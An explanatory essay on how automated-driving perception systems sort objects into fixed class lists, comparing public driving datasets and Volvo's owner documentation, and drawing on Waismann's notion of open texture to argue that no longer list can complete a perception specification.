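# Novel object types and the open texture of perceptual categories in automated driving

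## What is a driving system asked to recognise?

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. The system has to work out what is around the car, a task engineers call perception. Most perception systems assign whatever they detect to a category from a fixed list of object classes, such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone. Engineers draw up the list before the car goes on the road, where it then encounters things they did not have in mind, such as an animal that hops, a wheelchair user travelling backwards or a delivery robot on a crossing. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann held that everyday concepts leave some possible cases unsettled, however carefully people define them, and he called this open texture. If he was right, adding entries to the list may not be enough to cover every case.

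What a driving system must recognise depends largely on who is in charge of the car. Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, helps a human who supervises at every moment. An automated driving system does all the driving, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), a term from the engineering standard SAE J3016 for the conditions in which the system can work. Krzysztof Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, gives time of day, type of road, geographic area, traffic and weather as examples. A robotaxi's ODD might be one district of one city, at moderate speeds, without snow.

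### One pedestrian, from sensor to steering

When a woman steps off the kerb forty metres ahead of a robotaxi, its cameras record her colours and edges, which help most in telling what she is, but a flat image gives only a rough idea of her distance. Lidar sweeps laser pulses around the car and times their return. It locates her to within a few centimetres, but with few points and usually no further out than 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, through the Doppler effect, but locates objects less precisely than lidar. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a driving dataset combining all three sensors, describes these trade-offs.

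Lidar picks up few points from a person. *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes around adults and 2,156,470 lidar points belonging to adults, or about ten points per box.

Detection software turns sensor data into a box in space, described by three numbers for position, three for size and one for heading. Classification attaches a label, such as "pedestrian", usually with a confidence score. One neural network commonly does both at once. Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier moments, so that the software treats them as one object with a history and a speed. In the nuScenes benchmark, a detector may use only the last half second of sensor data, while a tracker may use everything since the scene began.

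The next step is prediction. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the former self-driving company Argo AI, provides an object's class and five seconds of its track, and the forecasting model must predict the next six seconds. The planner takes these forecasts as its main input and chooses a path and a speed. Some newer systems use a single network trained to do several of these steps, but the steps still describe the work fairly well.

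The class matters most towards the end of the chain. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second, bicycles 4 and cars 6.6, so over six seconds the typical distances are roughly 8, 24 and 40 metres. A tracker can measure the woman's present speed without her label, but the label helps predict what she might do next, because a pedestrian, unlike a car, can stop dead or turn on the spot. Wilson and colleagues tested a simple forecasting method on different types of object. The best of its six predictions missed the final position by an average of 5.87 metres for vehicles and 1.31 metres for pedestrians. They warn that this doesn't make pedestrians the easy case, since a small error about a person can matter more than a large one about a car.

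The class also affects how much room a car should leave. Traffic law in many places sets a minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist, so a planner can apply the rule only if the system has classified the object ahead as a cyclist. The class can determine whether the car should stop, too. Argoverse 2 has a class for school buses, which can halt traffic with a fold-out stop sign, and another for "official signalers", people with the authority to stop and direct vehicles. A car that classifies a police officer directing traffic as an ordinary pedestrian may avoid hitting the officer but fail to obey a signal to stop.

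### The gap between pixels and concepts

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes what perception has to achieve with a diagram called the perception triangle. Its corners are the real-world situation, the sensor data, and the conceptual representation, meaning the facts that the driving task needs. A concept gets its meaning from the situations in the world that it applies to. Perception has to go the other way, from the situation back to the concept, and does so indirectly, with sensors turning the street into data and algorithms interpreting the data. A woman in the street may be standing still, while the algorithm arrives at several hypotheses about her, each with some probability.

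Czarnecki and Salay's example of a concept is the pedestrian, whom they define as "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". The definition is sensible, but hardly any of it describes appearance. Being a rider is a relation between a person and a thing, whether someone is within a road depends on where the road ends, and "vehicle" needs its own definition. A programmer could not turn the definition into a test on pixels, so developers use supervised machine learning, in which people label recorded scenes and the software learns to reproduce their labels. Czarnecki and Salay stress that the recorded scenes necessarily contain only part of what the concept covers. They add that people may interpret the same definition differently, and they suggest measuring this by how often labellers disagree.

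Published definitions of a pedestrian differ. Argoverse defines a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, and who may be walking, standing, sitting or prone. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot. A man lying unconscious in the road is a pedestrian under the Argoverse definition but not under a literal reading of the *Mixed Signals* one, though most labellers would surely put a box around him anyway. Czarnecki and Salay's definition excludes a woman waiting on the pavement because she is not yet within the road, although a careful driver would watch her.

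A perception specification states in writing what a driving system must detect and recognise, and how reliably. On Czarnecki and Salay's account, a specification for pedestrians should list the states to recover, such as pose, extent, motion and activity, and whatever makes recognition harder within the ODD: poor light, people partly hidden, variations in clothing, and crowds. It should also set the distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian, how uncertain the result may be, and how quickly the system must produce it. Engineers get these figures from a hazard analysis, in which they go through the situations the ODD allows and estimate the crash risk of a perception error. A big pothole, for instance, is a safety matter, while a slightly rough surface affects only comfort.

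The quality of this specification matters because a perception system can cause a crash without any part of it breaking. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* describes how a function that runs on failure-free hardware and meets its specification exactly could still create serious hazards.

### Three lists for similar roads

Companies mostly keep their class lists private, but the lists for research datasets are public. The table lists the classes used for boxes around objects in three widely used datasets, with the class counts that Wilson and colleagues report.

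| Dataset | Classes labelled | Classes scored | The labelled classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | adult, child, construction worker, police officer, wheelchair, stroller, personal mobility device, car, truck, rigid bus, bendy bus, construction vehicle, ambulance, police vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, trailer, bicycle rack, barrier, traffic cone, debris, pushable or pullable object, animal |
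| Waymo Open Dataset | 4 | 4 | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | regular vehicle, pedestrian, bollard, construction cone, construction barrel, stop sign, bicycle, large vehicle, wheeled device, bus, box truck, sign, truck, motorcycle, bicyclist, vehicular trailer, truck cab, motorcyclist, dog, school bus, wheeled rider, stroller, articulated bus, message board trailer, mobile pedestrian sign, wheelchair, railed vehicle, official signaler, traffic light trailer, animal |

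All three datasets cover American city streets (nuScenes adds Singapore), but they sort objects into very different classes. nuScenes has a class for bicycles but not cyclists, the robotaxi company Waymo has one for cyclists but not bicycles, and Argoverse 2 has both. An ambulance has its own class in nuScenes, counts as a "truck" in Argoverse 2 along with garbage trucks and delivery vans, and could only be a "vehicle" in Waymo's list.

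Waymo's four classes are broad, so most of them contain many examples. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) count 6.1 million lidar boxes around vehicles, 2.8 million around pedestrians and 3.2 million around signs, but only 67,000 around cyclists, from 620 separate tracks. Waymo uses different classes for other tasks. It has 23 for labelling individual lidar points, including "Other Vehicle" and "Undefined". For predicting motion, it classes every moving object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist.

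Caesar and colleagues explain that they reduced the 23 classes in nuScenes to 10 by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Construction workers (9,161 boxes), children (2,066) and police officers (727) all fell below the threshold but were kept, because the team merged them with adults (208,240) into "pedestrian". Wheelchair users (503), people on personal mobility devices (395) and strollers (1,072) went to "void", even though the dataset's full label for each begins with "human.pedestrian". So rarity alone doesn't explain the result, since the team also judged police officers, but not wheelchair users, similar enough to ordinary adults to merge.

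Animals, debris, ambulances and police vehicles were also excluded, and the benchmark scores detectors only on the ten remaining classes. Half of the overall score is mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over those classes and over four tolerances for how far off a box may be, from half a metre to four metres. A detector could therefore rank first without ever finding a wheelchair or a dog. The 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as thirteen people, because labellers drew boxes twice a second through twenty-second scenes, so one wheelchair user in view throughout accounts for about forty boxes.

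Wilson and colleagues built Argoverse 2 partly to address this. They argued that existing datasets could not be used to evaluate stroller or wheelchair detection, and they looked for crowded scenes with under-represented objects until 26 of their 30 classes had at least 6,000 boxes. Judging by Argoverse's frequency ordering, the four classes that fell short are railed vehicles, official signalers, traffic light trailers and animals.

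The longer list needs catch-all classes too. "Wheeled device" covers anything that transports a person and fits no more specific class, from skateboards to golf carts. "Animal" covers every animal large enough to affect traffic that does not fit the cat, dog or horse categories. Of those three, only dogs have a class among the thirty, so by the written rules a horse on the road has no label. The exclusion of cats and horses is probably left over from a longer internal list, and a sensible labeller would work around it, but it appears in the published definitions of a dataset whose creators paid more attention than most to rare objects.

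The people who write these lists work within budgets and deadlines, and they are not always the people who build the car. Scale AI, which labelled nuScenes, says its contributions included deciding on the taxonomy and writing the labellers' instructions. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks that the dataset's own team then made on every tracked object. One convention the team enforced was that an object keeps the class it has in the first frame.

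### A class description for car owners

Carmakers sometimes tell the public what a class means in practice. Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, part of the owner documentation for the S90, describes several kinds of obstacle in surprisingly specific terms. City Safety is a driver-assistance function that warns the driver of an obstacle and can brake.

To detect a cyclist, Volvo's system needs the clearest possible information about the outlines of the bicycle and of the rider's head, arm, shoulders, legs, torso and lower body, "in combination with normal human movements". It detects only adults on bicycles made for adults. Volvo also warns about partially hidden cyclists, cyclists who stand out poorly from the background, clothing that hides the shape of the body, and bicycles loaded with large objects.

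The pedestrian entry requires the same body parts and the same normal movements. It also requires "bicycle contours", presumably copied by mistake from the entry above. The warnings include people carrying large objects and people shorter than 80 centimetres, about the height of a child in its second year. In the dark, the car's headlights must be shining on the person. If contrast is poor, which can depend on clothing or weather, the system may react late or not at all.

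Volvo's examples of large animals are moose and horses. The system needs to detect the animal straight from the side, moving as that animal normally does. The warnings list large animals that are partly hidden, facing towards or away from the car, or moving fast, as well as smaller animals such as cats and dogs. When Volvo tried its detection on kangaroos, it found that not every large animal moves like a moose. To be detected at night, vehicles must have their headlights and taillights on and clearly visible.

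Volvo's text starts from a different corner of the triangle than Czarnecki and Salay's definition. They define a pedestrian by the person's situation, while Volvo describes the outlines, contrast and kind of motion that have to reach the camera. A toddler who has wandered into the road and a man crossing with a mattress on his back are both pedestrians on their definition, but Volvo's warnings about what the system may miss include them. A horse is still a large animal when it bolts, and that is when a driver would most want help, but bolting may not count as "normal" movement, because Volvo doesn't tell owners which movements do.

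These limits don't make City Safety a bad product, and Volvo is candid about them. The entries for cyclists, pedestrians and large animals each end with a reminder that the driver is always responsible for driving correctly and keeping a safe distance. Driver assistance can work with a partial description of a pedestrian because a human driver is there to handle the cases it misses. An automated driving system has no such driver, so its engineers have to decide in advance what the car will do about the toddler, the mattress and the bolting horse.

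## What did Waismann mean by open texture, and is he right?

Friedrich Waismann was interested in cases that nobody thinks of, unlike the toddler, the mattress and the bolting horse, which an engineer can think of. He was an Austrian mathematician and philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, and he taught at Oxford from 1939. He introduced open texture in *Verifiability*, a 1945 symposium paper reprinted in a 1968 collection. In German he called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English phrase, according to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. The German may be the better name, because Waismann pictured a concept as having gaps through which doubt can seep in.

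### The claim under attack

The Vienna Circle's best-known doctrine was the verification principle. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, stated it in 1936: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." On this view, anyone who knows what "There is a cat next door" means knows what would show it to be true, and a sentence is meaningless if nothing could ever count for or against it. Waismann once held this view himself. The encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle* credits him with the principle's first explicit formulation, and Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, quotes a 1930 German article in which Waismann equates the sense of a sentence with the method of verifying it.

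In 1945 Waismann was arguing in particular against phenomenalism, the view that a statement about a material object can be translated, without loss, into statements about sense experience. On this view, "There is a cat next door" amounts to a long list of predictions about what someone would see on opening the door, feel on stroking the animal, and so on. Checking every prediction on the list would verify the sentence conclusively, but Waismann argued that the list has no end.

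According to *Verifiability Principle*, Schlick required only that verification be logically possible, so it wasn't enough for Waismann to point out that people lack the time or means to check everything. He had to show that even an observer with unlimited time could not finish checking, which is why his examples are so odd.

### The cat, the friend and the gold

A man says there is a cat next door, goes to look, and sees one. Waismann asks whether seeing it is enough to confirm the claim, or whether the man must also touch it, pat it and make it purr. Suppose he does all this, and the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Has he found a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties? Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote the passage and take its point to be that nothing has yet determined how the word applies to such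 an animal. Even if the man knows its size, its history and everything else he cares to measure, he lacks a rule for whether to call it a cat, because people learned the word from animals that stay cat-sized and so never needed one.

The second example concerns a particular person. Someone says, "There is my friend over there," and walks up to shake hands, but the friend vanishes. The obvious conclusion is that he was a delusion, but a few seconds later he is back, and his hand is solid. Neither "he was there" nor "I imagined him" now seems right, because both assume that people don't vanish and reappear. Open texture therefore affects statements about individual things as well as kinds.

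Waismann thinks scientific terms have open texture as well as everyday ones. His example is gold, which seemed to be exactly defined by the characteristic lines of its spectrum. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. He concedes that such things don't happen, but for him it is enough that they might. Chemists had defined gold only well enough to tell it from other metals and from alloys, because they needed nothing more.

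Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes another of Waismann's examples, which is more relevant to pedestrians. Waismann imagines a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, the width of an outstretched hand, and asks whether it is a man.

Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* holds of *a*. The object need not exist, so the absence of giant cats does not refute the claim. Waismann's conclusion about verification follows directly. As Margalit summarises it in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, so complete verifiability cannot be the test of whether a sentence means anything. Waismann preferred to say that observations strengthen or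 weaken an empirical statement.

Waismann thought that most empirical concepts have open texture, but that mathematical concepts do not. The rule that generates the natural numbers fixes what counts as a natural number, so no unexpected sort can turn up. Nobody can verify Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, by checking every even number, because there are infinitely many. But there is no doubt about what "even" or "prime" means.

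### Why a better definition leaves other doubts

The natural response to the giant cat is to amend the definition, for example to allow cats of any size or to require that a cat be under a metre long. Either change settles this case and is consistent with Waismann's view that definitions are always open to correction.

Ogleznev illustrates this with the word "vehicle", which might be defined as a machine that transports people and cargo. To exclude some doubtful cases, Ogleznev considers a stricter definition from the legal philosopher Brian Bix, which adds that the device must produce noise and pollute the air. This excludes bicycles, but new kinds of vehicle may also fail the stricter conditions. An electric car nearly does, since it has no exhaust and makes little noise at low speed. Almost everyone would still call it a vehicle and drop the conditions. Someone might then require a motor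 instead, which would include the electric car but leave it unclear whether an electric wheelchair is a vehicle.

Each correction limits the concept in one more direction, usually the one in which the last unexpected case arose. A definition would be complete only if its author had considered every fact that could matter, and nobody has a list of those facts. The new conditions also contain words, such as "motor" and "transport", whose meanings also have gaps. Waismann writes that the refining "will go on without ever reaching a final stage".

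Such surprises sometimes happen. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. People used "mother" without difficulty as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once reproductive technology separated the two roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the "real" mother. The word had depended on an assumption that nobody needed to state. Shapiro and Roberts think that much open texture, though perhaps not all, becomes apparent when an assumption like this fails. Speakers may then decide the new case, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

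### Vagueness, ambiguity and unfinished descriptions

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. His examples of vague words are "heap" and "pink", whose use fluctuates. If grains are taken from a heap one at a time, there is no obvious grain at which it stops being a heap. More accurate rules can remove vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, which settles all arguments about men of roughly that height. The rule would not settle what to say about a man who was 1.70 metres at breakfast and 1.90 by dinner. People can draw a line for a vague word because they know where its doubtful cases lie, but nobody knows where the next doubt about "cat" will come from.

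Waismann also called open texture "something like the possibility of vagueness", which makes the two sound closer than they are. The possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as, in Ogleznev's comparison, the possibility of error is not a kind of error. "Gold" may have no doubtful cases at present and still have open texture.

Ambiguity is simpler. A driver who hears that there is a crane in the road may not know whether to expect a bird or a machine, but the word has two settled meanings, and a little more context will show which one is meant.

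Waismann also observed that a description of a material object is never complete, a point easily confused with open texture. However much someone has said about a woman waiting at a kerb, they could always add something, such as the weave of her coat or the weight of her bag. He wrote that every description "stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities". This would be true even if every word in the description were perfectly sharp, because it concerns how much there is to say about a thing, whereas open texture concerns whether a word applies to it.

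The points are connected, however. Ogleznev explains that, for Waismann, verification is incomplete because definitions are, and definitions are incomplete because empirical descriptions are. We can always find out more about an animal, so it may turn out to have a feature that nobody considered when learning to call such animals cats.

### Hart's park

The phrase "open texture" is best known from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in *The Concept of Law* (1961), crediting Waismann in an endnote. His example is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. He wanted a middle position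 between formalists, who thought judges could deduce every decision from the rules, and sceptics, who thought the rules decided nothing.

Hart's roller skates differ from Waismann's cat that rises from the dead because Hart's readers knew exactly what roller skates were and had a word for them. The only doubt was whether one particular rule applied. Ogleznev quotes Bix's explanation that Waismann was writing about language in general, and Hart about applying and interpreting legal rules. On Bix's reading, as Zeifert reports it, Hart was making a policy case for leaving judges some discretion. Thornton also concludes that the two men described different phenomena. He blames the translation, since "open texture" drops the words "of concepts" and so made it easy to speak of the open texture of law itself.

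Zeifert disagrees, and holds that the difference is one of degree, from cases that are merely unforeseen to cases that nobody could have foreseen. Waismann's examples weren't all bizarre. He also mentioned "intelligent", because no one can fully specify how an intelligent person would behave. Zeifert does find a difference of direction, in that Waismann begins with a strange thing and asks what to call it, while Hart begins with a word and asks what it covers. Both directions matter in driving. Someone labelling a recorded scene has an object and needs a class, whereas an engineer reading a requirement about pedestrians has the class and needs to know which objects it covers.

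Bix and Thornton have the stronger argument, at least about the roller skates. Waismann's test is whether more accurate rules would remove the doubt, and a park authority could remove it by adding a sentence that lists what it allows. But Zeifert is right that the boundary is not sharp. Hart also wrote of situations "continually thrown up by nature or human invention", and inventions can produce cases that nobody had in mind when writing a rule, as lawmakers found when e-scooters arrived.

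### Doubts about meaning and doubts about fact

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had access to, and says that one of Waismann's key examples closely follows Wittgenstein's. This is presumably the vanishing friend, since a chair disappears and returns in much the same way in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Ben-Yami prefers Wittgenstein's version. His most serious criticism is that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge.

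Waismann's cat examples raise two different worries. When he asks whether an observer must make the cat purr, the worry is about evidence: the observer may have seen a stuffed toy, and more checking would tell him. When the cat grows to the size of a house, he may have all the evidence he wants and still not know what to call it. Waismann moves from one worry to the other within a few lines, and his repeated question about whether the observer can be "absolutely certain" encourages the reader to treat them as the same. But they call for different remedies. If a camera picks up a dim shape at the roadside, a better sensor may show what it is, but it would not help with a perfectly visible object that the word "pedestrian" neither includes nor excludes.

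The mistake doesn't defeat the argument, though. Shapiro and Roberts advise against putting too much weight on Waismann's talk of verification, and their definition avoids it by assuming that all the facts are known. On that reading, the man's uncertainty is only a symptom of the fact that nothing in the use of the word settles the case.

Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think people draw the boundaries of a concept only by defining it. This objection is surely right, since children learn "cat" from seeing cats, and developers who train perception software on labelled scenes also rely mostly on examples. But examples don't close the gaps any better than definitions do, because seeing a thousand ordinary cats doesn't settle whether a giant one would count as a cat.

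Ogleznev goes further than Shapiro and Roberts in treating open texture as a fact about concepts. He argues that it belongs to the nature of a concept, so a word has open texture even if no troublesome case ever appears, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. That seems a fair account of what Waismann meant, but Ogleznev also says we know a priori that no empirical concept can be conclusively defined. Waismann claimed only that most cannot be. Ogleznev himself cites Kyle Wallace, who argued in 1972 that some empirical concepts, including expressions of measurement, are closed.

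Measurement is a hard case for Waismann because a limit in metres looks completely definite. In a later series of articles, which Shapiro and Roberts discuss, he imagined three rods. When they are laid side by side, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, yet the first is always shorter than the third. If rods behaved like that, we would have to reconsider what "same length" means. Einstein forced a similar revision when he showed that sameness of length depends on a frame of reference. At the speed of city traffic the correction is far too small to matter, so an engineer can ignore it when stating a requirement in metres, but open texture is a bigger concern for a requirement about "vehicles".

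### Does a hidden nature settle the matter?

The strongest objection comes from the theory of natural kinds that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. They argued that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. For gold, that nature is its atomic number, 79. The strange substance is therefore gold if its atoms have 79 protons, whatever radiation it emits, and chemists do call radioactive isotopes of gold "gold". Similarly, a zoologist could examine the giant animal's genes and ancestry and might well conclude that it is a very unusual cat. On this account, Waismann mistook our ignorance of the answer for a gap in the concept.

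Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this, but they see limits to it. The theory works only where nature has the divisions it relies on, and biology deals with creatures whose evolutionary history resembles that of animals on this planet. It is also unclear what makes a word a natural-kind word, or whose intentions decide. And people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while a botanist groups them with oranges.

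The objection is still convincing for gold, which is probably Waismann's weakest example. It is less clearly convincing for the cat, because an animal with a cat's genes that returned from the dead might make biologists doubt that genes are what make an animal a cat. It doesn't apply to the vanishing friend, because finding out what he is made of would not tell anyone how to describe the seconds when he was gone.

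Even if the reply works for "gold" and "cat", it helps little with the words a driving system needs most. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct that words for artefacts such as "car" and "chair" have open texture, and the theory of natural kinds gives no reason to think otherwise. Whether something is a vehicle depends largely on what people use it for, so even a complete physical analysis of a sledge, a tram and a golf cart would not find anything they share that a garden shed lacks.

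"Pedestrian" is a mixed case. Pedestrians are human beings, and we know a lot from biology about what a human being is, so an essentialist might be able to rule on Waismann's one-span man. But nothing inside a human being makes her a pedestrian. A woman who walks to a stop, takes a bus and walks home is a pedestrian, then a passenger, then a pedestrian again, with the same genes throughout. Suppose she is strapped into a powered frame that moves her legs for her. One could say she is wearing the machine or riding in it. Her doctor and the manufacturer may know everything about her and the frame and still disagree, because the ordinary idea of walking assumed that people supply the effort themselves. People could settle this by deciding, but there is no hidden fact to discover.

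Shapiro and Roberts give the best reason not to be much troubled by open texture, which is that words need to be clear but not precise. A word is precise if its application is settled in every possible situation, and hardly any word outside mathematics is. It is clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people actually use it, and communication needs only that. By this standard "pedestrian" is clear, and it isn't a fault that our words don't settle cases like giant cats or powered frames. When a new situation comes up, speakers adjust the word. That works because speakers can notice the problem and agree on what to do, whereas a driving system uses classes that its engineers settled before it set out.

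## Why can't a longer list of object classes complete the specification?

Adding classes to a driving system's list helps when the system meets something the list left out, but a specification built from classes also depends on assumptions that no number of extra classes can guarantee. Argoverse 2 has 30 classes and the Waymo Open Dataset has four, and even a list of 300 would depend on these assumptions. They are easiest to see in the logical form of a single requirement.

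### What a requirement about a class leaves out

A requirement about a class C usually has this form: for every object x, if x is a C, the system must recognise x as a C and act accordingly. If C is "pedestrian", acting accordingly might mean expecting x to move at walking pace and giving way to x at crossings. A specification with n classes contains n such requirements, one for each of C1, ..., Cn.

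Each requirement in the specification begins with a condition of the form "if the object is a Ci". When an object belongs to none of the n classes, every condition is false, so nothing the car does about that object can break a requirement. If no class covers aircraft, for example, the car could drive straight into a light aircraft that had made an emergency landing on the road and still meet the specification. To rule this out, the engineers need a coverage claim, namely that every object the car meets belongs to at least one of the classes C1 to Cn.

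The claim that a list covers every object a car will meet is a claim about the world, so no definition can guarantee it. We know that every whole number is even or odd from what the words mean, but to know that every coin in a till is a penny or a pound, someone has to look in the till. Nobody can look at every object a car will meet over the next ten years, and some of those objects don't exist yet. A longer list makes the claim more likely to be true, but the claim is still a prediction.

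The engineers could make the claim true by definition by adding a class "other" for anything outside C1 to Cn, but the claim would then give no information about what the car will meet. They would also have to choose one behaviour for everything in the class, including both a plastic bag blowing across a motorway and a cardboard box with a child playing inside it. If the car always brakes hard, it will do so for plastic bags even when traffic is close behind, and if it always carries on, it will hit the box. Slowing down gently is a reasonable compromise on a residential street but a poor one at 110 kilometres an hour. The engineers could divide "other" into things worth braking for and things not worth braking for, but those are two new classes, and the system would need a way to tell them apart.

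The catch-all class "other" doesn't help with unclear meanings either. To put an object in "other", the system first has to rule out C1 to Cn. If it is unsettled whether a woman strapped into a powered walking frame is a pedestrian, it is also unsettled whether she belongs in "other". Designers still have good reason to want such a class, because detecting an object without being able to classify it is better than not detecting it at all.

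### Three ways for a list to fail

A specification made of classes works only if three conditions hold, and each can fail: the list must cover everything the car meets, the meaning of each class must determine which objects belong to it, and what the system assumes about a class must be true of all its members.

In a missing class failure, no class on the list fits the object, although people have an ordinary word for it. The aircraft on the road is an example. So is a horse, if a labeller follows Argoverse 2's written definitions literally.

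In an undecided case, the meaning of a class doesn't settle whether the object belongs to it. The woman in the powered frame is an undecided case for "pedestrian".

In a false class assumption, an object belongs to a class, but the system assumes something about the class that is untrue of that object. For example, a marathon runner is clearly a pedestrian, but she moves much faster than an average one. A system that assumes an average walking pace will predict that she covers 8 metres in six seconds, but a good amateur running at 4 metres per second will cover 24.

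Only the undecided case shows open texture in Waismann's sense, since it is clear what to call the aeroplane and the runner. The argument against the coverage claim doesn't depend on open texture, because a list of perfectly sharp classes can still leave something out. Open texture adds a second problem, which is that even someone with a complete inventory of everything on the road could not finish sorting it, because the meanings of the words would not determine where some items belong.

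Many reported failures are ordinary detection errors, in which the object's class is on the list, the object clearly belongs to it, the assumptions are true and the system still misses the object. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) altered photographs of cars by changing the contrast, blurring them or adding noise. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, then failed to recognise some of the cars, although people had no trouble.

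Ordinary detection errors can be frequent even if the list is perfect. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of a hypothetical detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. If it has to recognise one obstacle a minute in a city, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. If it has to recognise one obstacle an hour in the countryside, it fails once every thousand hours.

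Engineers reduce such errors with redundancy. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several algorithms on different sensors in parallel, since they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. But if the algorithms share a class list, they will all lack any class missing from it. Testing may not reveal the gap, because testers usually calculate detection rates from objects that people have labelled using that list.

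The same object can cause different kinds of failure on different lists. Waymo's list classes an ambulance as a "vehicle", so a system that assumes vehicles stop at red lights will be wrong about it. nuScenes has a separate class for ambulances, so engineers can drop that assumption for ambulances alone. Assumptions about broad classes are often false. Narrower classes allow better assumptions, but they also add boundaries where undecided cases can arise. A team that retrains its detector for a new class also has to check the old classes again, because, as another engineer in the interview study warned, a slight fault in a machine-learning component can degrade the whole system completely.

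### A rule book and three patches

Suppose a small company starts with four classes, each with a definition and a behaviour.

| Class | Definition | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | a machine on wheels that carries people or goods | keeps its distance and expects the vehicle to stay in lane |
| Cyclist | a person riding a bicycle | leaves 1.5 metres when passing |
| Pedestrian | a person on foot | gives way at crossings and expects the person to be able to step aside |
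| Animal | any living creature except a human being | waits for the animal to leave the road |

A car comes up behind a woman riding a horse. The system has no class for her because she is neither on foot nor on a bicycle. It does recognise an animal, so the car follows her slowly for two kilometres, waiting for the animal to leave the road. "Horse rider" is an ordinary term, so the list was missing a class. The company adds a fifth class for people carried by animals and programs the car to pass them slowly, leaving two metres of space.

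Later another rider dismounts and leads her horse past some roadworks. No animal is carrying her, so she is now a pedestrian by the company's definition and by anyone else's. The car stops close behind her and predicts that she will step aside, but she can't while she is leading a nervous half-tonne horse. This is a false class assumption. The company's second patch treats a pedestrian and whatever she is leading, pushing or carrying as one object, and leaves room for all of it.

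Then a car encounters a man pushing his broken-down hatchback, with one hand through the window to steer. The second patch classifies the man and the hatchback together as one pedestrian. The company had assumed that whatever a pedestrian pushes can stop and turn almost as easily as he can, which is dangerously wrong for a tonne of metal on a slope. The third patch keeps vehicles in their own class even when someone is pushing them.

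The third patch depends on the word "vehicle", and the car next meets a street trader pushing a food cart along the gutter. The cart has wheels and carries goods, but it has no motor or seat and moves only when the trader does. If it is a vehicle, the car should treat it separately from the trader and expect it to stay in lane. Otherwise, the car should treat the cart and trader together as one pedestrian. The company could measure every part of the cart and still leave undecided whether it is a machine that carries goods or a big tray on wheels. A fourth patch could declare that handcarts are not vehicles, which would settle the food cart but not a motorised suitcase that its owner sometimes sits on.

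Each patch was careful and handled the case that prompted it. But all the problems came from a small part of the subject, people with horses and people pushing things, and the other classes would have problems too.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes a similar sequence that begins with a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes wheelchair users. Someone writing a specification may therefore replace "pedestrian" with "person", then look up "person" and find "human", which hardly clarifies the term. According to the white paper, the writer keeps replacing terms with supposedly simpler ones "without ever reaching a fixed point". A footnote adds the caveat that a specification that leaves out wheelchair users may be wrong rather than ambiguous. The caveat is fair, because everyone knows that a careful driver must look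 out for wheelchair users, so the writer only has to correct the definition. The company can't do the same for the food cart, because there is no correct answer yet for it to find.

### What engineers call the open context

Engineers reached much the same conclusion when trying to apply their safety standards. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain that ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, implicitly assumes that engineers can specify everything a system does. Apart from defining a training set, engineers can't fully specify perception, so they can't fully verify it either, since verification compares a system with its specification.

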